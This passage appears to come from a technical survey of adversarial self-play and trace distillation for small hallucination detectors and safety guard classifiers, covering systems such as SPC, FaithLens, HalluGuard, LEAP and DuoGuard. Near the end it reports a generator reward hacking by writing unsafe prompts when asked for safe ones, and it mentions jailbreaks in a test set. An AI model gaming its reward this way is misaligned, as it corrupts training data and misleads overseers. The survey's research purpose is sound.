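SPC provides some of the most direct evidence on how evenly matched the generator and critic should be. After the first round, only 13.2% of the generator's valid errors fooled the new critic. When the team used this pairing for the second round, the critic's score on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then paired the same generator with the initial critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, and retrained the initial critic on the data from both rounds. The retrained critic scored 77.7%.

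Chen and colleagues suggest that the critic overfitted and had little to learn from a weak opponent. The way they build training examples supports the second explanation. They look for altered steps that the critic judges correctly in some of its four attempts and wrongly in others. If every error were equally likely to fool the critic, 78% of steps would qualify when the opponent's win rate is 32.5%, but only 43% when it is 13.2%. Without these examples, the first-round critic scored 75.0% instead of 76.8%.

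Wrong labels may be another reason, because they concentrate among the errors a detector misses. If 5% of the altered steps that pass the solver's test were actually correct, and the critic accepted 80% of those, these mislabeled steps would make up 12% of the generator's wins when its win rate is 32.5%, and 30% when it is 13.2%.

The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the paper doesn't specify which critic the team started from in the failed second round. The score also fell in a version without the mixed sets, from 75.0% to 71.6%.

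A mismatch can also develop in the other direction. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a model that solves problems trains alongside one that checks its answers. With the checker frozen, its error rate climbed above 35% as the solver improved, but it fell almost to zero when both learned. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) trains models that compare images with text, using four types of planted error and a model that repairs them. The share of repairs that passed verification rose from 36% to 63% during training, a sign, according to the paper, that the four types were becoming too easy. It proposes a wider range of errors, since a fixed list limits how far the generator can keep up.

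The generator also has to be penalised for errors that aren't real. Chen and colleagues trained one version only on altered steps that had passed the solver's test, rewarding those that fooled the critic, with no examples of failed alterations. Compared with the normal first-round generator, it did worse on both parts of the task:

| Generator | Altered steps that pass the solver's test | Passing steps that fool the initial critic | Both |
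|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.5% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| First round, normal training | 25.4% | 32.5% | 8.3% |
| First round, no failed alterations in training | 12.1% | 19.6% | 2.4% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The third generator was trained only on examples that had passed the test, yet it produced valid errors about half as often as before training. Filtering the data was not enough, because the generator never learned that harmless changes earn no reward.

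### Checking the step against a reference

A later system, described in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), does not use a solver. It starts from a mathematics dataset with complete reference solutions. The generator alters a reference step, and a program compares the two versions. The program first checks that the altered step is close to the original in length, wording and meaning. It then tests whether the algebra and numbers still agree, and whether the step breaks a rule, for example by dividing by zero or mixing units. The generator gets +1 for a wrong step that fools the detector, 0 for one that the detector catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct.

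This check can count a step as an error when SPC's check would not. In one test problem, a solver evaluates (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1 by cancelling the common factor. It gets 5, the expected answer, although the cancellation amounts to dividing by zero. A check based on the final answer would miss this error. The detector trained by Juneja and colleagues flagged the step, while a detector trained on data from a search guided by final answers marked it correct. The weakness of comparing with a reference is that an equally valid step may not match it.

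Juneja and colleagues alternated between training the two models, switching every five updates so that neither got far ahead. Half the detector's training examples were errors from current and earlier generators. They tested the detector by measuring how much it helped four solvers on five mathematics tests. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best rival detector, but a plain average of the scores in their results table gives 2.3. The detector had a larger advantage as a source of training rewards. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 86.8% on 500 competition problems, compared with 83.0% using the rival detector and 80.0% using rewards based on final answers alone.

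Replacing the 8-billion-parameter generator with a 13-billion one helped more than enlarging the detector by the same amount. This fits SPC's results with a weak generator, and Juneja and colleagues suspect that larger generators expose the detector to a wider range of errors. They also found that their detector accepted solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions didn't hold, such as using a test for alternating series on a series that doesn't alternate term by term. The program can check such conditions, so the detector probably missed these errors because the generator rarely wrote them, and a larger generator might close this gap. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) accordingly does not treat adversarial training alone as evidence that a detector is robust, and builds a varied, indexed archive of failures to test it with.

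*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains the detector against the solver itself, without planted errors. The solver is rewarded for right answers and for passages of reasoning that the detector rates as sound. The detector is rewarded for distinguishing the solver's passages from reference ones and, with half the weight, for scores that match whether the final answer was right. Most of its reward therefore depends on who wrote the passage, as in a GAN. This suits the goal of improving the solver. One 7-billion-parameter model rose from 54.0% to 61.3% on AIME 2024, and the detector is not used after training.

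### From solutions to factual claims

Several of SPC's lessons also apply outside mathematics. A hallucination pipeline can pair a generator with a detector of similar strength and penalise the generator for harmless changes.

The solver's test is harder to transfer to hallucination detection. If an answer wrongly states that the museum closes on Mondays throughout the year, no later calculation depends on that claim. Yang and colleagues note that hallucination detection has no off-the-shelf verifier, which is why their system relies on gates.

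The nearest equivalent would be to question a model that sees only the answer. A pipeline could ask it whether someone can visit on a Monday in July, first giving it the faithful answer and then the altered one. If the model is right with the first and wrong with the second, the change has misled it. But like the answer gate, this test needs known answers, one for every detail that might be false. An unused false remark may do little harm in mathematics, but in a summary or a reply to a customer it is still a hallucination.

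Comparing the altered text with a reference transfers more easily, because a pipeline that edits a faithful answer can use the original as the reference. However, the comparison only shows that the text changed, not whether the change is an error or a loose paraphrase such as "the colder half of the year".

The remaining option is another model's judgement, which *SEVA* (2026) uses in a loop for checking claims against documents. It measures the detector's error rate on each of six categories of error and writes new examples in proportion to that rate. If the detector were right on 90% of wrong dates and 60% of added details, added details would get four times as many examples. Unlike the rewards in SPC and Hallucination Self-Play, this directs the generator towards whole categories that the detector handles badly. GPT-4o-mini then checks the new examples, and the pipeline discards the roughly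 15% that fail.

But GPT-4o-mini may misread the same documents that the detector misreads. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) studies loops that test answers by running code. It concludes that outside feedback corrects only the mistakes that it can contradict and that the filter lets through.

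## Distilling reasoning traces into small hallucination detectors

The detectors in these closed loops earn their rewards for verdicts, so the contest gives them no examples of good explanations. A common way to supply such examples is to distil a larger model:

1. The developers collect documents paired with claims or answers, each with a label.
2. A teacher model reads each pair without seeing the label. It writes its reasoning, a verdict and sometimes a short explanation for users.
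3. Filters discard bad traces, starting with those whose verdict contradicts the label.
4. The student learns to reproduce the remaining traces through supervised fine-tuning.
5. Many developers then add reinforcement learning or preference training, which gives the student two outputs for the same input and teaches it to favour the better one.

Developers of harmful-content classifiers such as GuardReasoner follow much the same steps.

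HaluAgent, introduced by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Small Agent Can Also Rock! Empowering Small Language Models as Hallucination Detector*, is an early example. The team had GPT-4 check 2,500 labelled texts with tools such as a search engine, a calculator and a word counter. GPT-4 split each text into sentences, checked them one at a time and then reviewed its results. The team discarded records of these checks that had tool errors, bad formatting or a wrong verdict, and fine-tuned Baichuan2-Chat on the remaining 2,017.

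On texts like those in training, the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 79.7%. GPT-4 scored 85.1% with the same tools and 69.8% without them. The tools explain part of the smaller model's gain. For example, its accuracy at judging whether a text had the required length rose from 43% to 100%, because a word counter can check this directly. On HaluEval's questions, its accuracy rose only from 53.2% to 67.0%.

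### A right verdict for a wrong reason

Like the filters in Hallucination Self-Play and SPC, HaluAgent's doesn't test the reasoning. Take the museum notice again, with the false answer that the museum closes on Mondays throughout the year. A teacher could write either of these traces:

| | Sound trace | Flawed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The notice limits Monday closing to October to March. The answer extends it to the whole year. | The notice gives no closing day. The answer invents one. |
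| Verdict | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Label | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Filter's decision | Keep | Keep |

The flawed trace is wrong about the notice, which does give a closing day. A student model that learned to make the same mistake would also flag the faithful answer, "closes on Mondays from October to March". The trace would mislead a human reviewer too, because it points to the wrong words.

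Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse if it rewards only the final answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applied GRPO with such a reward to small reasoning models, and unsupported statements became more common in reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

A stricter filter could give the teacher both the altered answer and its faithful original, and keep the traces only if both verdicts were right. A teacher that had overlooked the closing day would probably reject both answers, so the filter would discard its trace. This would double the teacher's work and require a data set that contains such pairs.

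### Filtering for more than the verdict

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) filter the teacher model's explanations as well as its verdicts. They train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the output of DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, which they chose as the teacher because some rival reasoning models don't expose their full reasoning. They started with 35,554 public examples, including machine-written ones from MiniCheck and part of ANLI, a collection in which people wrote statements to fool a classifier. For each example, the teacher wrote its reasoning, then a short explanation for users, then a verdict.

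Three filters removed two-thirds of the examples:

| Filter | Condition for keeping an example | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The teacher's verdict matches the label | 14,258 | 21,296 |
| Explanation | The explanation makes the right verdict more probable | 4,363 | 16,933 |
| Diversity | The example helps with at least half of ten varied cases | 5,004 | 11,929 |

The teacher disagreed with 40% of the original labels. It later scored 84.4 on test sets with human-checked labels, so it probably wasn't wrong in every disagreement, and many of the training labels may have been wrong or debatable. The label filter can't distinguish bad labels from hard examples that the teacher misjudged, so it removes both.

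The explanation filter keeps an example if the teacher's explanation lowers the untrained student's perplexity on the right verdict. The student's input contains the document, the claim and the teacher's reasoning, and the pipeline measures perplexity before and after adding the explanation. For a one-word verdict, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the student assigns to that word. If the probability rises from 80% to 90%, the perplexity falls from 1.25 to 1.11 and the example passes. The flawed museum explanation could also pass, because "the notice gives no closing day" makes "hallucination" more probable.

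The diversity filter is meant to stop the data from concentrating on a few tasks or kinds of error. It sorts the examples into ten clusters by meaning and takes the most central one from each. The pipeline then shows each candidate to the student as a worked example, and keeps it if the student gives the right verdict a higher probability on at least five of the ten central examples.

After fine-tuning on the remaining traces, the student trained with GRPO on 16,714 further examples. Each attempt could earn three points:

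score = correct verdict + useful explanation + correct format

An explanation earned its point if it led a "novice", an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to the right verdict. The novice received the document, the claim and the explanation, but not the longer reasoning.

The novice reader has to be weak for this to work. When Si and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Think as the reader instead, the explanations got worse, probably because a strong reader can ignore a bad explanation and still answer correctly. A weak reader may instead believe a false explanation that happens to support the right verdict. The reward therefore measures how well an explanation leads the novice to the right verdict, not whether its reasons are true.

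### What each part of FaithLens contributed

The table gives the average macro-F1 over 12 test collections. The explanation score is GPT-4.1's average rating for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, out of 100.

| Version | Macro-F1 | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.3 | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 labels, no traces | 79.1 | None |
| **Full FaithLens** | **86.4** | **90.4** |
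| Without the label filter | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| Without the explanation filter | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| Without the diversity filter | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| Without any filter | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| Without fine-tuning on traces | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |

Training on unfiltered traces gave a lower score (81.2) than skipping the traces and going straight to reinforcement learning (83.4). Of the three filters, the label filter affected accuracy most. The explanation filter and the explanation reward mostly improved the ratings of the explanations, and their effects on accuracy (0.6 and 0.7 points) are too small to be sure of.

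The longer reasoning helped the student more than the short explanations did. Before reinforcement learning, a student trained on both scored 82.6, one trained on the reasoning alone scored 81.2, and one trained on the explanations alone scored 75.8. An explanation written for a user justifies a verdict but leaves out much of the checking that led to it.

The explanation ratings are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 rated explanations only where the verdict was right, so the ratings leave out the cases where a persuasive explanation does the most damage. None of its three criteria directly measures whether the stated reason is true. The flawed museum trace would qualify for rating and might lose few marks for readability.

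Si and colleagues also had three students compare FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples. The students preferred FaithLens for informativeness in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 12%, with the rest tied. For readability, they preferred GPT-4o in 23% of cases and FaithLens in 15%. The comparison did not test whether either model's explanations help people notice a mistaken verdict.

### How close FaithLens comes to GPT-5.2

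FaithLens averages 86.4 across 12 datasets, slightly above the 86.1 of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Eleven of the datasets are from LLM-AggreFact, in the version that Seo and colleagues cleaned. The other is HoVer, which contains claims that require evidence from several Wikipedia articles. On LLM-AggreFact alone, FaithLens averages 86.8 and GPT-5.2 averages 86.4.

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 performed about equally well. Si and colleagues calculated the models' costs on about 1,200 examples from these collections. If the scores come from the same examples, sampling error is about one point, three times the difference between the models. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the 12 collections and FaithLens on four, and they tied on HoVer. FaithLens's lead depends on news summaries from one collection, where it was 6.3 points ahead, and on meeting summaries, where it was 7.4 points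 ahead.

GPT-5.2 also had no worked examples in its prompt. Adding some raised GPT-4o from 76.1 to 82.5 and o1 from 76.8 to 85.1. An improvement of even one point would put GPT-5.2 ahead of FaithLens, but Si and colleagues don't report GPT-5.2's score with examples. The comparison is also a year old, so it provides little evidence about how small detectors compare with the best models of late 2026.

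The difference in cost is much clearer. Checking the 1,200 examples cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2, $1.20 with the teacher and about $0.10 with FaithLens, assuming GPU time costs $0.80 an hour. Smaller versions of FaithLens based on Qwen2.5 also did well, scoring 83.4 with 3 billion parameters and 84.9 with 7 billion.

### Learning from worse traces

FaithLens's student is trained only on traces that pass the filters. Preference training also uses bad traces, as examples of what to avoid. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) used preference training to build a 4-billion-parameter detector.

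A one-pass pipeline planted the errors. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote 86,024 web documents in 18 styles, such as reports and dialogues, and wrote one claim about each. Half the claims were faithful, a quarter contradicted the document, and a quarter added something that wasn't in it. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of its size, then judged each claim and justified their verdicts. The pipeline treated the larger model's reasoning trace as the good one and the smaller model's as the bad one.

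Two filters checked this assumption:

- The large model's verdict had to match the label. This left 83,020 pairs.
- Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large 2 each chose the better trace, judging the verdict, the coherence of the reasoning and the clarity of the justification. They didn't know which model had written which trace, and both had to choose the large model's. This left 75,360 pairs.

The consensus filter takes the reasoning into account, so it could catch the flawed museum trace. But the judges only compare two traces, so they would choose the flawed one if the small model's trace were worse. The judges are also not fully independent, since Llama-3.3-70B wrote the claims.

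Two human experts also chose the better trace in each of 100 pairs. They agreed on 75 pairs, and in 71 of those they preferred the large model's trace. Their disagreement on the other 25 suggests that the better trace is often unclear, even when one model is far larger.

Only 3.5% of HalluGuard's traces failed the label filter, compared with 40% in FaithLens. The teachers and the data differ, but HalluGuard's planted errors are probably much easier to spot. In one published example, the document reports that Apple's shares reached a record after the company beat forecasts, and the false claim is that they fell sharply after it missed them. Few of the natural errors in RAGTruth are this obvious.

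Bergeron and colleagues trained the student with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines imitation and preference in one loss:

loss = imitation loss on the good trace − λ × log(r / (1 + r))

Here r is the odds of the good trace divided by the odds of the bad one, where a trace with probability P has odds P / (1 − P). λ sets the weight of the preference term. If the student gives both traces the same probability, r is 1 and the term adds 0.69λ to the loss. If r is 4, the term adds only 0.22λ. Training therefore raises the odds of the good trace relative to the bad one while the student learns to write the good one.

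The scores below are average balanced accuracies on LLM-AggreFact, which contains natural errors:

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Change from full version |
|---|---|---|
| **Full HalluGuard** | **75.7%** | |
| Without the consensus filter | 75.3% | −0.4 |
| With reasoning switched off | 67.6% | −8.1 |
| Imitation only, without preferences | 48.1% | −27.6 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 73.8% | −1.9 |

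The model trained by imitation probably scored only 48.1% because it often broke the strict output format. Bergeron and colleagues count any answer outside that format as wrong. The untrained model scored 73.8%, and guessing would score 50%. The drop is therefore weaker evidence for preference training than it looks, and it doesn't show how well the imitation-trained model could recognise hallucinations.

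The whole pipeline improved the untrained model's score by only 1.9 points, and nearly all of that gain came from two of the 11 collections. The score fell on five others and rose from 83.7% to 84.0% on the RAGTruth portion. HalluGuard caught 984 of the 1,266 hallucinated claims in that portion but also raised 1,396 false alarms, so only 41% of its alarms were right. Training on planted errors seems to have taught the student little that it didn't already know about most natural ones.

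The justifications improved more clearly. GPT-4o rated their consistency at 4.51 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the 32-billion-parameter teacher and 3.58 for the small model that generated the bad traces.

### Learning from failed checks

Failures can also improve the teacher before distillation begins. *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEAP, a detector that plans each check and then uses tools to carry it out. LEAP tests statements against outside evidence, so it mostly detects false statements rather than statements that a given document doesn't support.

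LEAP's teacher, GPT-4o mini, plays four roles. A planner writes a strategy for checking the claim, an actor carries it out, a critic scores the result, and a reflector diagnoses failures. For the museum, the first plan might be to search for the opening hours. If the search returned only the summer hours and led to a wrong verdict, the reflector might suggest searching for each season separately. The system stores this advice, and the planner retrieves it for similar claims.

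The critic's score is

advantage = final result + γ × expected result after the step − expected result before it − λ × number of tool calls,

where γ and λ are weights. A check scores well if it reaches the right verdict, does better than the critic expected and uses few tools.

The students train only on checks with a positive score. Advice drawn from failed checks still improves the later plans that the students learn to imitate, whereas HaluAgent discarded its failures. LEAP's student also reviews each plan before carrying it out and revises it if the predicted score is too low.

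The student based on Qwen2.5-7B performed about as well as its teacher:

| Test collection | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | HaluAgent's method, same base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 73.7% | 74.2% | 70.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.3% | 69.8% | 54.7% |
| XTRUST | 64.5% | 64.0% | 61.9% |

Each test had 300 examples, so the differences between teacher and student are well within sampling error. LEAP's advantage over HaluAgent's method was large only on MMLU-Pro. LEAP's training checks came from datasets that included HaluEval and MMLU-Pro, so some of this advantage may come from training on similar questions.

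The planning itself probably helped too. In one legal example, a claim wrongly described an accidental death as attempted murder. HaluAgent searched for the whole claim and missed the error, while LEAP looked up the legal elements of each crime and found it. Removing the review of plans lowered F1 on MMLU-Pro from 75.3 to 71.6. Also replacing the learned plans with a fixed strategy lowered it to 55.0, but all of that version's published scores are identical to HaluAgent's, so the comparison may include other differences between LEAP and HaluAgent.

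### Traces written in a contest

LEAP's four roles work together, and HalluGuard's two trace writers never respond to each other. *NanoFlux* (Anantha, Hor and colleagues, 2025) does take its traces from a contest, but uses them to teach general reasoning instead of hallucination detection.

A 4-billion-parameter model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet take turns as attacker and defender. The attacker combines ideas from several benchmark questions into a new one and writes a worked solution. A judge, OpenAI's o3, checks the question and solution by running Python code or searching the web. The defender then tries to answer the question without seeing the solution. The pipeline keeps the question if the defender fails or succeeds by a substantially different method.

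The contest produced 200 questions with solutions in each of three fields. Anantha and colleagues used them to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on each benchmark's full training set:

| Benchmark | Before training | Full training set | 200 contest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMHard (mathematics) | 48.1% | 57.4% | 63.3% |
| GenomeBench (genetics) | 52.8% | 57.6% | 61.3% |
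| MultiMedQA (medicine) | 35.6% | 44.7% | 61.2% |

A few traces from a contest can evidently teach a small model a lot. The experiment doesn't show that the contest was necessary, because the main results include no model trained on traces from a teacher working alone. Claude is much stronger than the other player, so most of the questions that a defender failed were probably written by Claude and put to the small model. If so, the method is close to ordinary distillation from Claude, with o3 as a filter. A fair test would compare these questions with 200 that Claude wrote and o3 checked, without using a defender to select them.

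The medical result is also uncertain, since Anantha and colleagues report 61.2% in the main comparison but 66.4% in their test of different data sizes. In that test, 150 questions gave a better result, 69.0%, than 200 did. The researchers suggest this happened because the pipeline had to accept weaker questions to keep the larger set varied.

They also graded the solutions from 1 to 5 for qualities such as coherence and correctness. Models trained on grade 4 solutions outperformed those trained on grade 5 solutions, by 75.0% to 66.0% in medicine and 63.3% to 52.2% in mathematics. The grade 5 solutions were shorter and may have left out steps that help a small model learn. They were also rare, making up only 8 of the 200 in mathematics, so the result may partly reflect the lack of data.

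In Hallucination Self-Play, Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter detector on reasoning traces that a 7-billion-parameter model had written before any self-play. This gave a macro-F1 of 82.5 on the cleaned LLM-AggreFact, and two rounds of self-play raised it to 84.4. FaithLens, with twice as many parameters and a far larger teacher, scored 86.8 on the same datasets. Its 3-billion-parameter version scored 83.7, slightly below the self-play detector, so a large teacher may not be essential.

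On this benchmark, Yang and colleagues also trained the detector for equally long on errors from a generator that was never updated, a comparison missing from their RAGTruth results. After one round, the detector scored 83.3 with the fixed generator and 83.8 with the updated one. After two rounds, the scores were 73.6 and 84.4. The second round therefore helped only when the generator was updated, and even then the detector scored only 1.1 points higher than after one round with the fixed generator.

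The next table separates the source of the traces from the source of the examples:

| System | Source of the examples | Source of the traces | Adversarial traces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluAgent | Mostly existing data sets | GPT-4 | No |
| HalluGuard | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B, with worse traces from Qwen3-0.6B | No |
| LEAP | Existing data sets | GPT-4o mini in four cooperating roles | No |
| FaithLens | Existing data sets | DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | No |
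| NanoFlux | Attacker | Attacker, after the judge's check | Yes, but for general reasoning |
| Hallucination Self-Play | RAGTruth, then a trained generator | Base model, then the detector itself | Only during self-play |

All four systems that distil a hallucination detector from a larger model use a teacher without an adversarial generator. Their results support distillation, but do not show that self-play would produce better reasoning traces. Testing this would require training two students of the same size, one on traces a detector produced before self-play and the other on traces it produced afterwards.

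### Accuracy, cost and delay

Experiments disagree on whether written reasoning makes a small detector more accurate, and none of the comparisons below isolates its effect:

| Detector and measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination Self-Play, 7B, F1 on RAGTruth | 80.5 | 74.3 | Different training data and numbers of rounds |
| HalluGuard, 4B, balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact | 67.6 | 75.7 | One model, trained to reason and then prevented from doing so |
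| FaithLens before reinforcement learning, 8B, macro-F1 on 12 collections | 79.1 | 82.6 | 52,000 unfiltered labels against 12,000 filtered traces |

HalluGuard scores 67.6% with its reasoning switched off. This shows how much that model depends on reasoning, but a model trained from the start to give only a verdict might score higher. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version gives no explanation and scores 77.4% on the same benchmark, above HalluGuard's 75.7%. In FaithLens, some of the improvement may come from removing doubtful labels. A student trained only on the labels of the 11,929 filtered examples would separate the effect of filtering from that of the reasoning traces, but Si and colleagues don't report one.

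ClearCheck, Seo and colleagues' detector, provides a more direct comparison because it can either reason first or answer immediately. It was trained on reasoning traces from Llama-3.1-405B, and Si and colleagues report that its results are the same in both modes. Training on traces might therefore improve a detector even when it doesn't write any in use.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning improves average accuracy in safety and hallucination detection but can reduce recall when the operator allows very few false alarms. This may be because a model assigns near-total confidence to a verdict after generating an argument for it, so its confidence gives the operator little help in separating clear errors from doubtful ones.

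Reasoning always adds delay. FaithLens writes its reasoning, explanation and verdict in that order, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it slower than a detector of the same size that outputs only a label. At 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, a 300-token trace delays the verdict by three seconds. That may be too long for an application that has to check every answer before showing it to the user.

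An operator could instead have a detector give a quick verdict on every answer and write a trace only after an alarm. If it raised 120 alarms in 1,000 answers, it would write 88% fewer traces. The verdicts would lose any benefit of reasoning first, which might be nothing for ClearCheck and about eight points for HalluGuard. The detector would also explain each alarm only after raising it, so it might justify a false alarm instead of correcting it.

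## The same method for harmful-content classifiers

Developers also use these pipelines to train guard models, which are classifiers that flag harmful requests to an assistant or harmful replies from it. Like hallucination detectors, guard models have to be small because an operator may run them on every message. The main difference is that a hallucination label comes from comparing an answer with a grounding document, while a guard model's label comes from applying a written policy on what an assistant may not do. Checking a generated example's label therefore requires judging what the policy covers.

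### Labels that depend on a policy

Suppose a museum's chatbot has a policy against helping anyone get past the building's security, and a visitor asks whether the display cases have alarms. The visitor may be curious or planning a theft, so two careful readers of the policy could label the question differently. They are much less likely to disagree about the false answer on Monday closing, because the notice specifies the months.

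Experts often disagree about whether an assistant has helped with a malicious request. In *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026), three annotators with cybersecurity experience judged this for 3,900 conversations, using guidelines the team had revised in five stages. At least one annotator saw a violation in 1,284 conversations, but all three did in only 224. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.385, compared with 0.81 for the people who labelled HaluEval's ordinary chatbot replies.

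How a developer treats doubtful cases affects how the classifier performs. Nvidia released two versions of its Aegis guard model, one that treats the category "Needs Caution" as harmful and one that treats it as harmless. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared both with other guards. The strict version had the higher F1 on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts (77.7 against 70.5), and the lenient version had the higher F1 on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot (73.0 against 70.0).

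A guard can also score badly because a test uses a different policy from its own. In the same comparison, OpenAI's moderation tool had an F1 of 79.0 on OpenAI's test set but 25.4 on ToxicChat. Part of that gap probably comes from the jailbreaks in ToxicChat, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards.

### A generator that changed the labels

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 300-million-parameter guard model trained at Apple. Experts define the risk categories, and people write seed examples for each, including borderline ones. Language models then paraphrase the seeds and write new queries on related topics and in other styles. In the experiments, this produced a million queries, half safe and half unsafe.

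The team treats all the resulting labels as unreliable and describes three ways to clean the data:

- **By loss:** The classifier trains with an extra term that spreads out the losses of individual examples. Suspect examples then form a separate high-loss group, which the pipeline removes.
- **By similarity:** The pipeline keeps a synthetic query only if its numerical representation is close to that of a real example.
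- **By vote:** Several language models judge each query against the policy. The pipeline discards the query if they confidently disagree with its label.

Only the vote checks the label against the policy. The other two methods look for examples that are unusual for the classifier or unlike real data, so they may remove difficult examples whose labels are correct.

Cleaning made a large difference on ToxicChat. Removing the high-loss group from the public training data raised F1 from 49.2 to 58.9. For synthetic queries based on ToxicChat, filtering by similarity raised F1 from 55 to 77, the highest ToxicChat score in the paper. But this filter selects queries that resemble ToxicChat's own validation examples, so the improvement may not carry over to other traffic.

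The synthetic queries may also contain an artefact of how they were made, because an "uncensored" model (one modified to refuse less) wrote the unsafe queries and a model with ordinary safeguards wrote the safe ones.

The adversarial stage starts from cleaned public data and works as follows:

1. The classifier trains on the data, and the pipeline records its loss on each example.
2. The pipeline drops the 20% of examples with the highest loss as probable mistakes. From the rest, it selects those with above-average loss.
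3. A generator of 7 billion parameters is fine-tuned on these hard examples and writes 10,000 new ones.
4. The classifier trains on the new examples.

In another version, the generator also trains through GRPO, with the classifier's loss as its reward. The results below are for ToxicChat. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance over all alarm thresholds, whereas F1 depends on the threshold used.

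| Training data | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Plus examples from the fine-tuned generator | 57.2 | 78.3 |
| Plus examples after one round of GRPO | 56.6 | 77.6 |
| Plus examples after two rounds of GRPO | 47.0 | 69.4 |

Ilin and colleagues read the generated text and found reward hacking. The generator was writing unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones. The classifier classified these prompts correctly, but the pipeline counted the results as errors and rewarded the generator for them. Hallucination Self-Play's generator failed in much the same way without its gates. In both cases, the reward did not depend on whether the text matched its label.

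The largest drop in F1 came before any reinforcement learning, so reward hacking can't explain it. AUPR rose at that step, which means the classifier had become better at ranking prompts by risk. A different threshold might have recovered much of the lost F1. After the second round of GRPO, both F1 and AUPR were below their starting values.

The paper reports beating earlier results on ToxicChat, HarmBench and WildGuard, another set of safety prompts. By F1, no single version in the adversarial experiments beats the earlier guard model on all three. The version trained on cleaned public data is ahead on ToxicChat and WildGuard, and the one with the fine-tuned generator is ahead on HarmBench and WildGuard. The HarmBench comparison is also doubtful. The team's version of that test contains only unsafe prompts, so AUPR is always 100 and a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect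 score. The earlier model's AUPR is 90, so its test must have included safe examples. On OpenAI's test set, the earlier model leads by an F1 of 81.4 to 61.5.

The team chose the 300-million-parameter model after it outscored Mistral-7B on ToxicChat, 23.1 to 20.7. Both scores are very low. WildGuard's own guard model, which is built on Mistral-7B, scores 70.8 in Liu and colleagues' tests. The comparison therefore probably reflects the training setup more than how large a guard model needs to be.

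### DuoGuard and languages with little data

Most labelled safety data are in English. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DuoGuard, a closed loop built to generate examples in French, German and Spanish. The team collected about 2.1 million labelled examples from public sources, 81% of them in English. Preparing these data already required deciding what to count as unsafe. In one source with three annotators per item, the team counted a prompt as unsafe if any annotator did, but a reply only if all three did.

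The classifier has 0.5 billion parameters and the generator has 8 billion. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator writes eight new prompts based on each seed example, in the target language and with the same intended label.
2. An untrained copy of the generator rates each prompt's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The pipeline keeps prompts rated 1 or 2 if they should be safe, and 3 or more if they should be harmful. It also removes refusals and prompts whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters.
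3. The classifier judges the remaining prompts. Those it gets wrong join the training data, and the classifier trains again from scratch.
4. The generator learns from pairs of prompts to prefer those that fooled the classifier over those that didn't.

The rating in the second step adds the check that Apple's reward lacked, but it isn't independent, because the generator's own base model produces the rating. The team also reports no human review of the synthetic labels.

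The third step keeps only prompts that the classifier apparently misjudged, so any remaining wrong labels make up a larger share of the data, as in the hallucination pipelines. The generator also gets little feedback about such mistakes. A prompt that fools the classifier but fails the rating serves as a bad example only when the pipeline has no correctly classified prompt to use instead. In the Self-Play Critic experiments, a generator trained without examples of failed alterations became worse at producing valid errors.

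Deng and colleagues proved that the two players converge to an equilibrium in an idealised version of this game, where the classifier learns to predict the label that the generator was told to preserve. If the generator turned safe prompts into harmful ones, the classifier would learn to call them safe, so the proof doesn't guarantee correct labels. The proof also requires a large value of β, the parameter that limits how far the generator can move from its starting point. The experiments used β = 0.01, which is far too small.

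Across six test collections, DuoGuard's average F1 was 74.9 in English and between 71.9 and 73.9 in the other three languages. Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard model, averaged 63.4 in English and 61.3 in German. DuoGuard was also more than three times as fast, taking 16 milliseconds per input to Llama Guard 3's 59.

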